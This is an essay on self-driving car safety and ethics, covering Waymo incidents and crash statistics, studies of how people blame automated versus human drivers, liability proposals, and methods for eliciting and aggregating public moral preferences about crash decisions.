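On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company suspended the service. It explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge of these requests had caused a backlog.

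Waymo's figures include crashes in which someone drives into a stationary robotaxi, but not crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi, such as when a driver swerves round it and hits somebody else. Waymo has a fair reason for this, since police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. But neither set of figures would show a fire engine stuck behind a row of stalled cars.

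A crash rate also doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. A thousand cars that stop for ten minutes during the same emergency can paralyse a city, while the same stops spread over different days would only be a nuisance. Human drivers seldom all make the same mistake at once. The usual margins of error assume that crashes happen independently, which they would not if every car received the same faulty update overnight.

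In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. Teoh and colleagues report that the child was nine years old and had minor injuries, and that federal investigators opened an inquiry. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before hitting her. The company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

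If that estimate is right, the car reacted much better than a person would have. But a good reaction does not excuse approaching too fast, and the estimate does not show whether 17 miles per hour was a sensible speed on that street. A careful driver who sees double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time slows down before any child appears, which a comparison of last-second reactions leaves out.

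The software had gaps beyond school buses. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In both cases, cars that can be excellent at avoiding collisions misread a situation that most people understand at once.

### Which demands are reasonable?

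If human drivers kill more people than self-driving cars would, it is a mistake to demand that the cars never kill anyone, or that they be ten times safer than people just because they are machines. Waiting for a better robotaxi does nothing for a pedestrian killed by a drunk driver in the meantime. It is also a mistake to treat one terrible crash as proof that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

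Passengers are right to want a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a sober, attentive driver, rather than the average driver. They are choosing to give up control, and not all of them would otherwise travel with an average driver. Waymo's cars probably meet this standard for injuries.

It is also reasonable to demand that no group of road users be worse off. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, but its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher. The cyclist figure was based on only three crashes, and Waymo's records were more likely than police records to include minor collisions with cyclists. Waymo's latest figures show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists. Even so, a cyclist in 2024 could not have learned from the overall figure whether the cars made her safer, so a regulator should ask for each group's rate separately.

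A company with a low injury rate must still make sure its cars stop for school buses, keep out of the way in an emergency and slow down near children, just as a surgeon with an excellent survival rate must still wash her hands. The company can test whether its cars do these things without waiting for anyone to get hurt, for example by driving them past a parked school bus a thousand times on a closed road or simulating a citywide power cut.

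People can insist on these duties without rejecting the crash data. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, until it had fixed the fault. Such a pause would lose some of the safety benefit, but only for a few hours a day, and the cars could still prevent crashes the rest of the time.

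## Why is a car blamed differently from a human driver?

People usually blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same crash, apparently because they expect a computer to react faster than a person. They tend to blame the human more if avoiding the crash would have required understanding how people behave. Their judgments change again when a person and a car share the driving. Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. If they are right, somebody has to agree in advance to take responsibility for the car.

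### The same crash with a different driver

In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) showed 206 people in Britain six illustrated stories about a vehicle in a hazardous situation. Half read that the driver was a computer system and half that it was an experienced person, both with an "impeccable safety record". In one story, a child runs out between parked cars and the vehicle swerves. Depending on the version, it hits nothing, hits a parked car, or hits the parked car and injures its passenger.

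In five of the six stories, people blamed the computer more than the human, but only when the vehicle hit something, not after a near miss. In the sixth, in which a pedestrian crosses the road by a stopped bus, they blamed the human more. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a good driver who sees a stopped bus to think that passengers might be crossing, but do not expect this of a computer.

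Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on another 200 people, using stories with strong or weak warning signs. In the strong version, a pedestrian at the kerb faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out. In the weak version, he faces away and steps backwards into the road. People blamed the human more when the warning was strong and the computer more when it was weak, but the effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.032). Franklin, Awad and Lagnado had earlier found that harder situations reduced blame for people and machines equally. Zhang and colleagues reply that "difficulty" covers too many things to test their idea.

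These expectations could make people too lenient. Predicting what pedestrians will do is a basic part of a self-driving car's software, so a company should not escape criticism just because the public assumes computers cannot do it.

People trusted the computer less than the human in all six stories, even the one about the bus. Their trust in the computer after a crash correlated strongly with what they already thought of self-driving cars (about 0.6), whereas their trust in the human driver correlated much less with their view of drivers in general. Zhang and colleagues compare this to how people see members of other social groups as all alike. But cars in one fleet usually run the same software, so a fault in one is good evidence of a fault in the rest, though not in another company's cars.

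The Cardiff researchers then looked at vehicles that bend or break a rule. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) described vehicles crossing the centre line in nine situations. For 129 participants it was a broken line, so British law allowed the manoeuvre if it was safe. For another 152 it was a solid double line, and crossing it was illegal.

With the solid lines, people blamed the car more than the human for the same manoeuvre and trusted it less. With the broken line, they blamed the car more only in emergencies, such as when a pedestrian stepped out. When the vehicle was just passing a cyclist or a tow truck, they didn't blame the car and the human significantly differently. The researchers suggest that nobody questions the decision to swerve in an emergency, so people judge how well the driver swerved, and they expect more skill from a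 computer.

Luck also affected the ratings. Average blame for crossing the solid lines was 5.5 out of 10 if the vehicle then hit something and 2.9 if it narrowly missed, although the manoeuvre was the same. A company that designs its cars to cross double lines as human drivers do should therefore expect a harsh reaction to the first collision, even if the policy is sensible.

### Objecting to the decision or to the decider

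Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, asked people in China to rate from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for either a human driver or a driving system to make the decision in crash dilemmas. Participants gave one rating before they knew what the decision was and another afterwards.

In the first experiment, 254 people considered a scenario in which another car has knocked a black car out of control. The black car can continue ahead and kill two pedestrians or swerve and kill one. Participants preferred swerving, and they preferred a human to decide. Across both ratings, a human who swerved averaged 4.02 and a system that swerved averaged 2.94.

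In the second experiment, with 269 people, swerving meant going over a cliff and killing the driver. Before participants knew the decision, they rated the human at 4.00 and the system at 2.27. After they learned it, the gap halved, with ratings of 3.50 for the human and 2.65 for the system. The gap almost disappeared among participants who learned that the car had stayed in its lane and killed the two pedestrians. Their rating of the human fell from 4.03 to 2.92, while their rating of the system rose from 2.24 to 2.77.

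Participants' reported emotions followed a similar pattern. When the car went over the cliff, they felt more contempt, anger and disgust towards the system than towards the human driver. When it stayed in its lane, they felt less contempt and anger towards the system. This may not be a double standard, because the acts differ morally. A driver who goes over a cliff to save two strangers sacrifices his own life, while a system that does so sacrifices someone else's. A driver who stays in his lane saves himself instead of the pedestrians, which a system can't do because it has no life to save.

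In *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) asked 529 people, mostly students in seven countries, to rate decisions about whom to hit in an unavoidable crash from one to five stars. The ratings did not differ significantly between human and AI drivers. But participants gave AI drivers about 0.7 fewer stars than experienced human drivers when rating the general statement that such a driver may make ethical decisions.

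Caro-Burnett and Kaneko suggest that people's stated opinions partly reflect what they think society believes. When they gave some participants a version of the statement that began "Regardless of what society may think", the score for AI drivers rose by about 0.4 stars, roughly half of the gap between AI and human drivers. Choi, in *People may unconsciously trust autonomous vehicle decision-making*, quotes Caro-Burnett as saying that the difference "vanishes" with this wording, but the working paper's figures don't support that. The gap may have shrunk by even less than it seems, because the analysis combined all the wordings for human drivers, and the new wording may have made people more generous to humans too.

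A simpler explanation for at least some of the contrast is that a person can think a car made the right choice in one crash and still not want cars to have the authority to make such choices. Similarly, someone might agree with a judge's verdict but object to how the judge got the job.

### When a person and a car share the driving

With driver assistance, both the person and the machine can make a mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2019) described cars with a main driver and a second driver that could intervene. In some versions the person drove and the machine monitored, and in others the machine drove and the person monitored. A pedestrian died in every version.

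When the second driver wrongly overrode the main driver's safe decision, people blamed whichever of them, human or machine, had made the mistake. But when the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, people blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine, on a scale from 0 to 100. People blamed the machine and its maker less when a person was present.

| Both drivers fail to avoid the pedestrian | Blame for the car or its maker |
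|---|---|
| The car drives alone | 75.6 |
| The car drives and a person monitors | 59.5 |
| A person drives and the car monitors | 48.5 |

Awad and colleagues worry that juries with this bias would be too lenient with manufacturers, and that governments may therefore have to set safety standards for shared driving themselves. At least one jury was not lenient. FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* describes a fatal 2019 crash in which neither a Tesla driver nor the Autopilot software braked at a junction. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla partly liable and awarded $43 million for pain and suffering and $200 million in punitive damages. One verdict does not refute the experiments, especially since survey participants read only a paragraph rather than hearing weeks of evidence as a jury does.

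Other research has found the opposite bias. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports that people in a study of partly automated cars blamed the system and its manufacturer more than the driver. Wording may explain some of the disagreement. In one such experiment, Liu and Du described the system's failure as a "malfunction" and the driver's as "inattentiveness", which are not equivalent faults.

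The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* reports an example, in which participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash.

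People who are not driving can also be blamed. Zhai, in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people hold the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than taxi passengers. Participants did not think the occupants had more control, but expected them to foresee what might go wrong with such a car. In Yamazoe and Yamaguchi's *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), 21 of 34 staff at a Japanese fire station named the crew on board as most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed on an ordinary trip, even though the crew did not have to touch the wheel or pedals. One participant would refuse to use automated driving on those terms.

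### What each could and should have done

Most of these findings make sense if people assign blame by asking what each party could have done to prevent the harm, and what it should have done given its role. They expect a computer to react quickly and follow rules, and a person to read a situation. A driver who has agreed to watch the road, or a crew whose job is to get a patient to hospital, has duties that a taxi passenger does not. People seem to blame a person they think has such duties, even if that person could hardly have carried them out.

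That is unfair to the driver. If a company designs a car that lulls people into looking away, it should share the blame when they do. Burke Robertson (2024) recommends that courts treat the driver and the car as one system when dividing liability. This would let a court consider whether the company gave the driver a job that people cannot do well.

Some of the extra blame placed on self-driving cars may come from dislike of the technology. Rachlinski's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports that 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for an identical accident. Different expectations of the two drivers could explain that result, but not why the judges also treated the same injuries as more serious when a self-driving car had caused them.

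Manufacturers also worry about paying for accidents that other people cause. Marchant (2020) concludes that they are right to, because courts may often hold them liable even when the car was not at fault. Courts can fairly ask whether the car could have avoided a crash caused by another driver's mistake, since good drivers often do, but they shouldn't assume that it could have just because it is a computer. The car's recordings should help settle the question, because they can show when the danger became visible and how much time was left to brake.

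### The responsibility gap

All these experiments assume that somebody deserves the blame. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine can learn, perhaps nobody does. He called this the responsibility gap.

His argument relies on the common view that it is fair to blame people only if they had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. Suppose that a robotaxi hits and kills a woman pushing a bicycle piled with bags, because its neural network has learned to treat her as roadside clutter. The passenger was reading, and the engineers never chose this behaviour or saw it in a test. The car caused the death, but it cannot understand an accusation or feel guilt. On this view, it seems that no one can fairly be blamed for her death.

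The AV experts who say that designers make the car's decisions would deny that there is a gap. Designers did choose the training and the tests, but this doesn't show that they could have foreseen this particular mistake.

A better reply is that a company that puts thousands of learning machines on public roads can foresee that some will fail, even if it cannot predict how. If it tested them carelessly, it deserves blame for exposing people to that risk. If it tested them thoroughly and the risk was low, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a well-maintained tyre bursts. The gap in responsibility is then much smaller than it first appears, though the woman's family may still want more than an assurance that everyone was careful.

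"Once something has happened, it has been foreseen," the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told Fortune (2020), so manufacturers should not get to make the same mistake twice. By that standard, Waymo's later failures to stop for school buses in Austin were harder to excuse than the first.

*Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) discusses a doctrine that lets courts infer negligence from a car accident itself, even if its cause is "more or less a mystery". This can get the victim compensation, but it does not show that anyone deserved blame, so paying damages does not close the gap if the gap concerns blame.

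### Taking responsibility in advance

Someone can also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong, just as a loan guarantor agrees to pay if the borrower cannot. They are then responsible even if they could not have foreseen the failure. Manufacturers, operators and governments could each do this for self-driving cars, and each would give people a different reason to trust them.

Volvo and Audi have pledged to take responsibility for their cars' crashes in self-driving mode. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* argues that such pledges show which companies are confident in their cars, because a promise to pay for every crash is expensive if the cars are dangerous. This is a useful signal, but a rich company could afford the promise even if its cars were mediocre. BBC Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles*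 adds that relieving drivers of liability pushes companies to deal with safety problems before crashes happen. A manufacturer's pledge therefore makes a car more trustworthy only if the company also investigates and corrects its failures.

A robotaxi operator is in an even better position to take responsibility. It decides where and in what weather the cars drive, and it can withdraw them overnight, which the manufacturer of a privately owned car usually cannot do. If the operator answers for the car, the car's trustworthiness depends partly on how the operator runs it. The same model could deserve trust in one fleet but not in another whose managers ignore complaints. Holding private owners or passengers responsible would make little sense, because they cannot inspect or change the software.

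The state already takes on some responsibility when it allows the cars on the road, and the public seems to agree. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* surveyed 396 people and found that they put little blame on the users of fully autonomous cars and a good deal on manufacturers and the government. A government could compensate victims from a public fund or, as some have begun to do, decide in law who must pay. If it vouches for the cars, people also have to trust its inspectors. In a second experiment, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko found that telling people their government was introducing ethical decisions made by AI improved ratings of the AI in Japan and the United States but lowered them in Bolivia and India, where political institutions are weaker.

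In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell argues that a driver's fault will stop mattering once travellers no longer drive, and proposes strict liability, which means paying for harm without anyone having to prove fault. The damages would go to the state instead of the victim, who would need compensation from another source, such as insurance. This scheme could make crashes costly enough to encourage safer cars. But a victim's family might reasonably feel that a payment to the state does not make anyone accountable to them, and it is hard to call a car trustworthy if nobody owes an explanation to the people it hurts.

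## How are people's moral preferences collected, and how reliable are the answers?

The public prefers to save the larger number of lives in most versions of the question researchers ask. Answers to more specific questions, such as whether a car should favour children or whether people would ride in it, depend much more on the wording, the options offered and what people have just read, so a single survey is not enough reason to build one of these more specific preferences into a car.

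Researchers call the collecting of preferences elicitation. Each method of doing it makes some kinds of mistake more likely than others.

### Forced choices

The most common method, which the Moral Machine used, is to describe a crash with two possible outcomes and make people pick one. It costs little, and people can't avoid the trade-off by answering that the car should brake in time.

A choice experiment, like the Korean one by Kim and colleagues, does the same by asking people to choose between whole products. If people split evenly between a $40,000 car with a 2% yearly chance of an accident and a $43,000 car with a 1% chance, they value the lower risk at $3,000 on average. By varying other features too, researchers can estimate how much people would pay for each one. But the choices are hypothetical, so people may say they would pay more than they actually would.

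Both methods can measure only what the researcher thought to include. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023), Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues tested how much the answers depend on such decisions. In November 2021, they showed 406 people eight scenes in which a car could either carry on towards pedestrians or swerve and endanger its passengers. The scenes varied the number of people on each side and the colour of the traffic light. Each participant saw them from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. About half had only 15 seconds to answer. Everyone could choose "no preference", and they did so in 18.9% of cases.

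A survey with only two options would have recorded nearly a fifth of these answers as preferences that people did not report having. But "no preference" could mean that someone is undecided, finds both outcomes equally bad or refuses to choose between lives. The option that Bigman and Gray offered, to treat both groups equally, is a definite view about how cars should behave, so a good survey would offer it alongside "no preference".

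The time limit had a smaller effect.

| | Swerve | Continue | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-second limit | 64.4% | 16.9% | 18.7% |
| No limit | 60.8% | 20.1% | 19.1% |

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to swerve under time pressure, but the evidence is weak. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the analysis left out about 90 answers from people who ran out of time. If none of those people would have swerved, the swerve rate under the time limit would have been 60.7%, almost exactly the same as without the limit. That is an extreme assumption, but people who run out of time are probably more torn than those who answer quickly.

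The viewpoint made no significant difference, and people still showed the familiar preferences. They chose to swerve in 81% of cases when the pedestrians outnumbered the passengers and the car had a red light, but in only 46% when there were fewer pedestrians than passengers and the car had a green light.

Willingness to use a self-driving car was much less stable. Every participant read six descriptions of self-driving cars and rated how likely they were to use each car. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.56 for neutral technical descriptions, 0.43 for descriptions that emphasised crashes, and 0.69 for descriptions that mentioned benefits or compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers. Tolmeijer and colleagues attribute the differences to framing, since the cars all performed comparably.

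Some of the swing may have been reasonable, though, because someone who does not know how often human drivers crash learns something important from the comparison and should perhaps change their mind. Everyone also read the descriptions in the same order, so the effect of the wording is hard to separate from the effect of having read more. Even the two neutral descriptions received different scores (0.49 and 0.62). A poll on whether people would ride in a robotaxi means little unless the pollster reports what respondents were told.

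### Simulators and virtual reality

Written dilemmas measure what people think is right, but people might act differently on a road. Virtual reality lets researchers study actions that would be unethical to stage. Participants see the people they might hit and have seconds to decide, while instruments record their heart rate, sweating and eye movements. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers on the subject.

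The gap between what people say and what they do is biggest in the footbridge case. In one experiment with 40 people, 20% of those who read about it thought pushing the man was acceptable, and 10% said they would do it. Of those who faced the scene in virtual reality, 70% pushed him. Several later experiments found a gap in the same direction.

Virtual reality seems to change people's answers less in driving dilemmas than in the dilemma about pushing a man off a bridge. One pair of experiments compared text with virtual reality and found minimal differences, with participants favouring younger people over older ones and women over men in both. This is reassuring for anyone who relies on written surveys about crashes. Steering towards one lane or another may feel less personal than pushing someone, so a vivid scene has less effect.

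The order in which participants see the text and virtual reality versions of a dilemma can also affect the comparison. In an experiment on trolley cases, participants who read the text first often switched to saving the larger number once they were in virtual reality, while those who started in virtual reality tended to give the same answers afterwards on paper. A researcher who gives everyone the text first could therefore overestimate how much the format changes people's answers.

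Studies conflict on how physical arousal relates to moral choices. In one trolley experiment, participants who were more physically aroused were less likely to sacrifice one person for five. In another they were more likely to, and a third found no relationship. We therefore can't yet use a person's pulse to determine which of their answers is the considered one.

The evidence on self-sacrifice is just as uncertain. Bergmann and colleagues found that most participants would drive into a chasm to save a large enough group. But none did so in a study of 15 people that compared drivers with passengers. Many of the samples in the review are this small, and some may overlap. The papers by Bergmann and colleagues and by Faulhaber and colleagues both report 189 participants, so their agreement may not be independent evidence.

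Moral preferences are hard to measure under time pressure. In one simulator experiment, 32 drivers had two seconds to react to five pedestrians. When the alternative was to hit one person, only 43% did so. But more than a third of drivers hit the five even when the other lane was empty, though they had no moral reason to. With so little time, the experiment was measuring how well people steer, so the 43% figure is not good evidence that the other drivers objected to sacrificing one person.

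Critics also doubt that participants treat these scenes as real. In one trolley study, participants hovered above the tracks, and in another, the people about to die showed no sign of noticing. In a driving study, participants steered with a keyboard after a warning tone. Better technology could fix many of these flaws, but the more convincing a fatal crash becomes, the harder it is to justify showing it to volunteers. According to one principle in the review, if it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, it is also wrong to do so in a simulation that feels real.

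Ordinary driving raises no such difficulty. A headset could let people feel the difference between a car passing their bicycle at one metre and at two, which is hard to convey in a questionnaire. But most of the driving studies that Pucci and Gagliardi review are about fatal dilemmas, where the method is weakest.

### Interviews that challenge the answer

Surveys and simulators usually record only one answer, so they would not have shown that many of the Basel experts wavered or changed their minds when an interviewer altered the details.

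Interviews also reveal people's reasons, which can differ even when their answers are the same. Two experts may both want the car to hit the boulder, one because they think the car's occupant accepted the risk and the other because they think cars must never drive on pavements. A programmer who knew only their answers could not predict that, if the occupant is a child, only the first expert has a reason to reconsider.

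However, a changed answer is hard to interpret. The new detail may have exposed a principle, or the expert may have been too polite to keep disagreeing. If interviewers only argue against the first answer, they will also miss people who would have held it more firmly after hearing an argument in its favour. It would help to use a fixed series of challenges, such as putting two people in the car, then five, then ten, and to note where each expert changed sides. The method would still be slow and practical only with small samples.

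### Rating what the car should consider

Researchers can also ask people directly which considerations matter, instead of inferring this from their choices. People might spare a child because children are vulnerable, because children have lived fewer years, or because a child's death causes more grief. The Moral Machine cannot distinguish these reasons. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish them using a list of attributes adapted mainly from medical ethics.

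In one study, 100 people viewed pairs of traffic scenes, one with lives at stake and one with little danger. In one of the fatal scenes, an empty car with failed brakes must hit either a supermarket cashier or a lawyer. For every scene, participants rated how relevant each attribute was, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"), and explained their decisions.

| Average relevance | Life-or-death scenes | Ordinary scenes |
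|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| A person's responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| "Fair innings" (everyone should get to live a certain number of years) | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Whether the car obeys the law | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
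| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

The low score for social status fits what people said elsewhere when they could ask for equal treatment. About half of the participants thought the list was incomplete, and Gros and colleagues added harm to the surroundings and energy efficiency at their suggestion.

The eventual aim is a formula like a motion planner's cost function, with a weight for each attribute. Relevance scores cannot supply those weights, because participants could give every attribute a 5 and never had to say how much of one they would give up for another. Physical harm scored 4.61 and arrival time 1.99, but this does not mean that harm matters 2.3 times as much, and it does not show how many seconds a car would have to save to justify a slightly greater risk to a cyclist.

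Gros and colleagues found that participants' ratings of physical harm, psychological harm, legality and damage to the car differed significantly between the two types of scene, and suggest that the weights may need to change with the situation. The weights may not need to change, because an ordinary scene has less harm to avoid, so harm would contribute less to the total even at the same weight. Participants who rated harm lower may have been judging how much of it was at stake rather than how bad it is. The sample was also narrow, since all participants were under 35 and recruited on campus. Gros and colleagues aimed to test the method, and they draw no conclusions about which attributes a car should use.

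### Citizens' forums

With all these methods, people usually answer before they have learned much about the subject. In a citizens' forum, participants spend hours or days learning about it, questioning specialists and debating with one another before anyone records their conclusions.

The British government commissioned one such forum in 2018. McCool (2019), in *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (CAV stands for "connected and automated vehicle"), reports on workshops with 158 people in five places, from Glasgow to Abergavenny. Each place had three workshops, and some participants also tried a simulator or rode in an automated vehicle. Most participants were positive overall, but they wanted to know whether the cars would be safe, whether everyone could use them, who would be in control and how the transition would work.

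Some groups discussed crash dilemmas, but only briefly. Many participants were uncomfortable with programming cars to prioritise some lives over others. The groups talked much more about disabled passengers, the cost of travel and who would be accountable for a crash. The organisers influenced the agenda, for instance by giving people a list of 33 topics to choose from. Even so, dilemmas take up far more space in academic surveys than they did in these conversations.

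Participants' answers also depended on whom they met at the forum. Some met specialists who explained how insurance might work and became less worried about accountability, while those who didn't have that opportunity stayed worried. Riding in a pod at ten miles an hour made some people think that full automation was further away than they had assumed. Participants also expressed more positive views when they voted than when they talked, so a summary based only on the votes would have missed much of their concern.

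The Department for Transport's *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023) describes a larger exercise. In 2022, 177 people in Alnwick, Manchester and Taunton took part in three weeks of workshops and rode in a self-driving vehicle, and another 64 people came from groups such as teenagers and disabled people. The researchers surveyed them before the workshops, afterwards and six months later, and ran a separate national survey of 4,027 people for comparison. At the start, only 11% of participants said they knew "a fair amount" about self-driving vehicles, and nobody claimed to know "a great deal". Most people who answer polls on the subject presumably know about as little.

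The information that most influenced participants was the high percentage of collisions in which human error plays a part. After hearing it, they broadly accepted for the rest of the workshops that self-driving vehicles could make roads safer. But the statistic does not show how many of those collisions self-driving cars would avoid, or how many new ones they would cause. Crash rates per mile would have been better evidence. When one fact can influence participants this much, organisers should let critics of the technology help choose the material.

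Even after learning more, people in the countryside and in towns thought the vehicles would suit cities better, while people in Manchester thought they would suit towns and the countryside. Each group saw the practical problems on its own streets more clearly than those elsewhere.

*Rejecting acceptance*, a paper on what self-driving policy can learn from public dialogue, argues that public engagement often assumes awareness will lead people to accept the technology and then adopt it. This treats them as future users instead of citizens. A citizen may conclude that a street should have fewer cars of any kind, but can't give that answer in a forum that only asks what would make people comfortable with self-driving cars.

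Newer research addresses narrower questions. In *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues studied what the public thinks of the "careful and competent" human driver, the benchmark in British law. The government used research into public perceptions for its draft safety principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

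At the University of Leeds, Cass, Brown and colleagues held eight workshops in 2024 on private and shared vehicles. UKERC's *Investigating Public Views on (Shared) Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that the project also included a choice experiment. In the 2018 forum, people were reluctant to share unless it cut the cost of a journey by at least 25–50%, and some would not share at any price because they feared for their safety. A choice experiment can test that percentage on many more people, but a workshop is better at revealing such fears.

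The main weakness of forums is their small size. McCool calls the 2018 findings illustrative, not statistically representative. People who give up several days to talk about transport may also differ from those who don't, and by the end participants know more than the public they are supposed to represent. Their conclusions are therefore better evidence of what people would think if they had time to learn than of what people think now.

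### Language models as respondents

A language model could answer a million dilemmas for less than the cost of one workshop. Researchers have already asked such models the 2015 questions about self-sacrifice, and it is tempting to go further and replace human respondents with them.

A language model used in place of survey respondents has probably been trained on text about the Moral Machine. If its answers match the website's results, they may be copied from them, so the match is not independent evidence. Developers also train models to give answers that people find acceptable, which could make those answers more egalitarian than the public's. A model that predicts the average answer correctly can still misjudge how much people disagree, and a policy on crashes needs to account for the minority. Before replacing respondents with a model, researchers should check its predictions against unpublished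 answers from real people, separately for each group whose views it is meant to represent.

Models are more useful for preparing a survey. A researcher could use one to find ambiguous wording or suggest considerations missing from a list like the one Gros and colleagues used. But even a perfectly accurate model could not replace a public consultation, because people have a claim to be asked about risks that others impose on them.

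### Turning answers into a rule

When people disagree, even perfectly reliable answers do not settle what a car should do. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed settling disagreements by a kind of automated vote. They meant it only for cases where the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not specify what to do.

They started with 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine. The system describes each outcome, x, with 23 numbers, such as how many children or dogs would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. It then estimates a set of 23 weights, β, for each visitor. The visitor's score for an outcome is β·x, which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The probability that the visitor prefers outcome x to outcome z is:

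P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

The function Φ converts the difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 84%. The system averages everyone's weights in advance, because evaluating a million models would take too long when a car is about to crash. The car then scores its options with the average weights and chooses the highest-scoring one.

Noothigattu and colleagues compared this shortcut with a vote among the individual models. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. The agreement is high, but the comparison tests only the averaging, not whether the individual models represent the visitors. Each visitor gave about 14 answers, fewer than the number of weights to be estimated. In a simulation with just 10 weights, models based on 30 answers per person picked the right winner 84.3%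 of the time, and models based on 100 answers did so 92.4% of the time.

The researchers acknowledge this problem and expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people. This works for random mistakes, but a bias that most visitors share will remain however many people answer. If the two-option format leads people to favour executives over the homeless, the average will favour executives too.

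Averaging can also be unfair to minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a population with two groups, each of which agrees internally. By their formula, the minority gets its way less often in disputed cases as the groups disagree more. A 30% minority gets its way in about 26% of disputed cases if the groups disagree about half of all possible cases, but in only about 13% if they disagree about five in six.

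People could also exaggerate their preferences. If the majority knows what the minority will report, it can overstate its view until the average matches what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever both groups settle on fixed reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every disputed case. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, but pressure groups would have plenty of reason if a government announced that the answers would control real cars.

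One alternative is to pick a person at random for each decision and follow their preferences. This is proportionate and gives nobody a reason to lie, but the car would occasionally follow somebody with appalling views. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead tests voting rules that aim to give each group a fair share of influence over a series of decisions, using models of countries' Moral Machine preferences as the voters. Sharing influence this way could mean that a car kills someone it would have spared the week before because it was another group's turn, a reason the victim's family could hardly accept.

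Sometimes there is no clear majority view. Suppose 100 people rank three rules for a car: (A) cause the least total harm, (B) protect the most exposed people, and (C) keep the traffic rules.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A: least total harm | B: protect the most exposed | C: keep the traffic rules |
| 35 | B: protect the most exposed | C: keep the traffic rules | A: least total harm |
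| 25 | C: keep the traffic rules | A: least total harm | B: protect the most exposed |

Suppose people vote on three rules, two at a time. Rule A beats B by 65 to 35, and B beats C by 75 to 25, yet C beats A by 60 to 40. Whichever rule the government picks, a majority would prefer another one. Better surveys would not help, because each person's own ranking is already consistent. This is known as Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French philosopher.

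The winner then depends on the voting procedure. If only first choices count, A wins with 40 votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, B wins with 110 points to A's 105 and C's 85. If the public votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. An official who knew the rankings could make any of the three options win by choosing the procedure.

A system that averages scores always puts the options in a single order, so it would never reveal this problem. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that all common voting rules accept the option their average model scores highest. But the rules agree only because the system has already replaced a divided population with variations on one average voter. The points system in the example is also an average, and it picks B without showing that 65 people prefer A. Anyone who uses such a system should publish the head-to-head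 results as well as the winner.

### Which method for which question?

A government deciding how self-driving cars should overtake cyclists would need to ask several questions, and no single method suits them all.

| Question | Most suitable method |
|---|---|
| What matters to cyclists, passengers and other drivers? | Open interviews, then ratings with room to add considerations |
| How much delay would people accept for a given reduction in risk? | A choice experiment with a representative sample and a "no preference" option |
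| How close is frighteningly close? | A simulator, with participants on a bicycle as well as in the car |
| Do people's reasons hold up when the details change? | Interviews with a fixed series of challenges |
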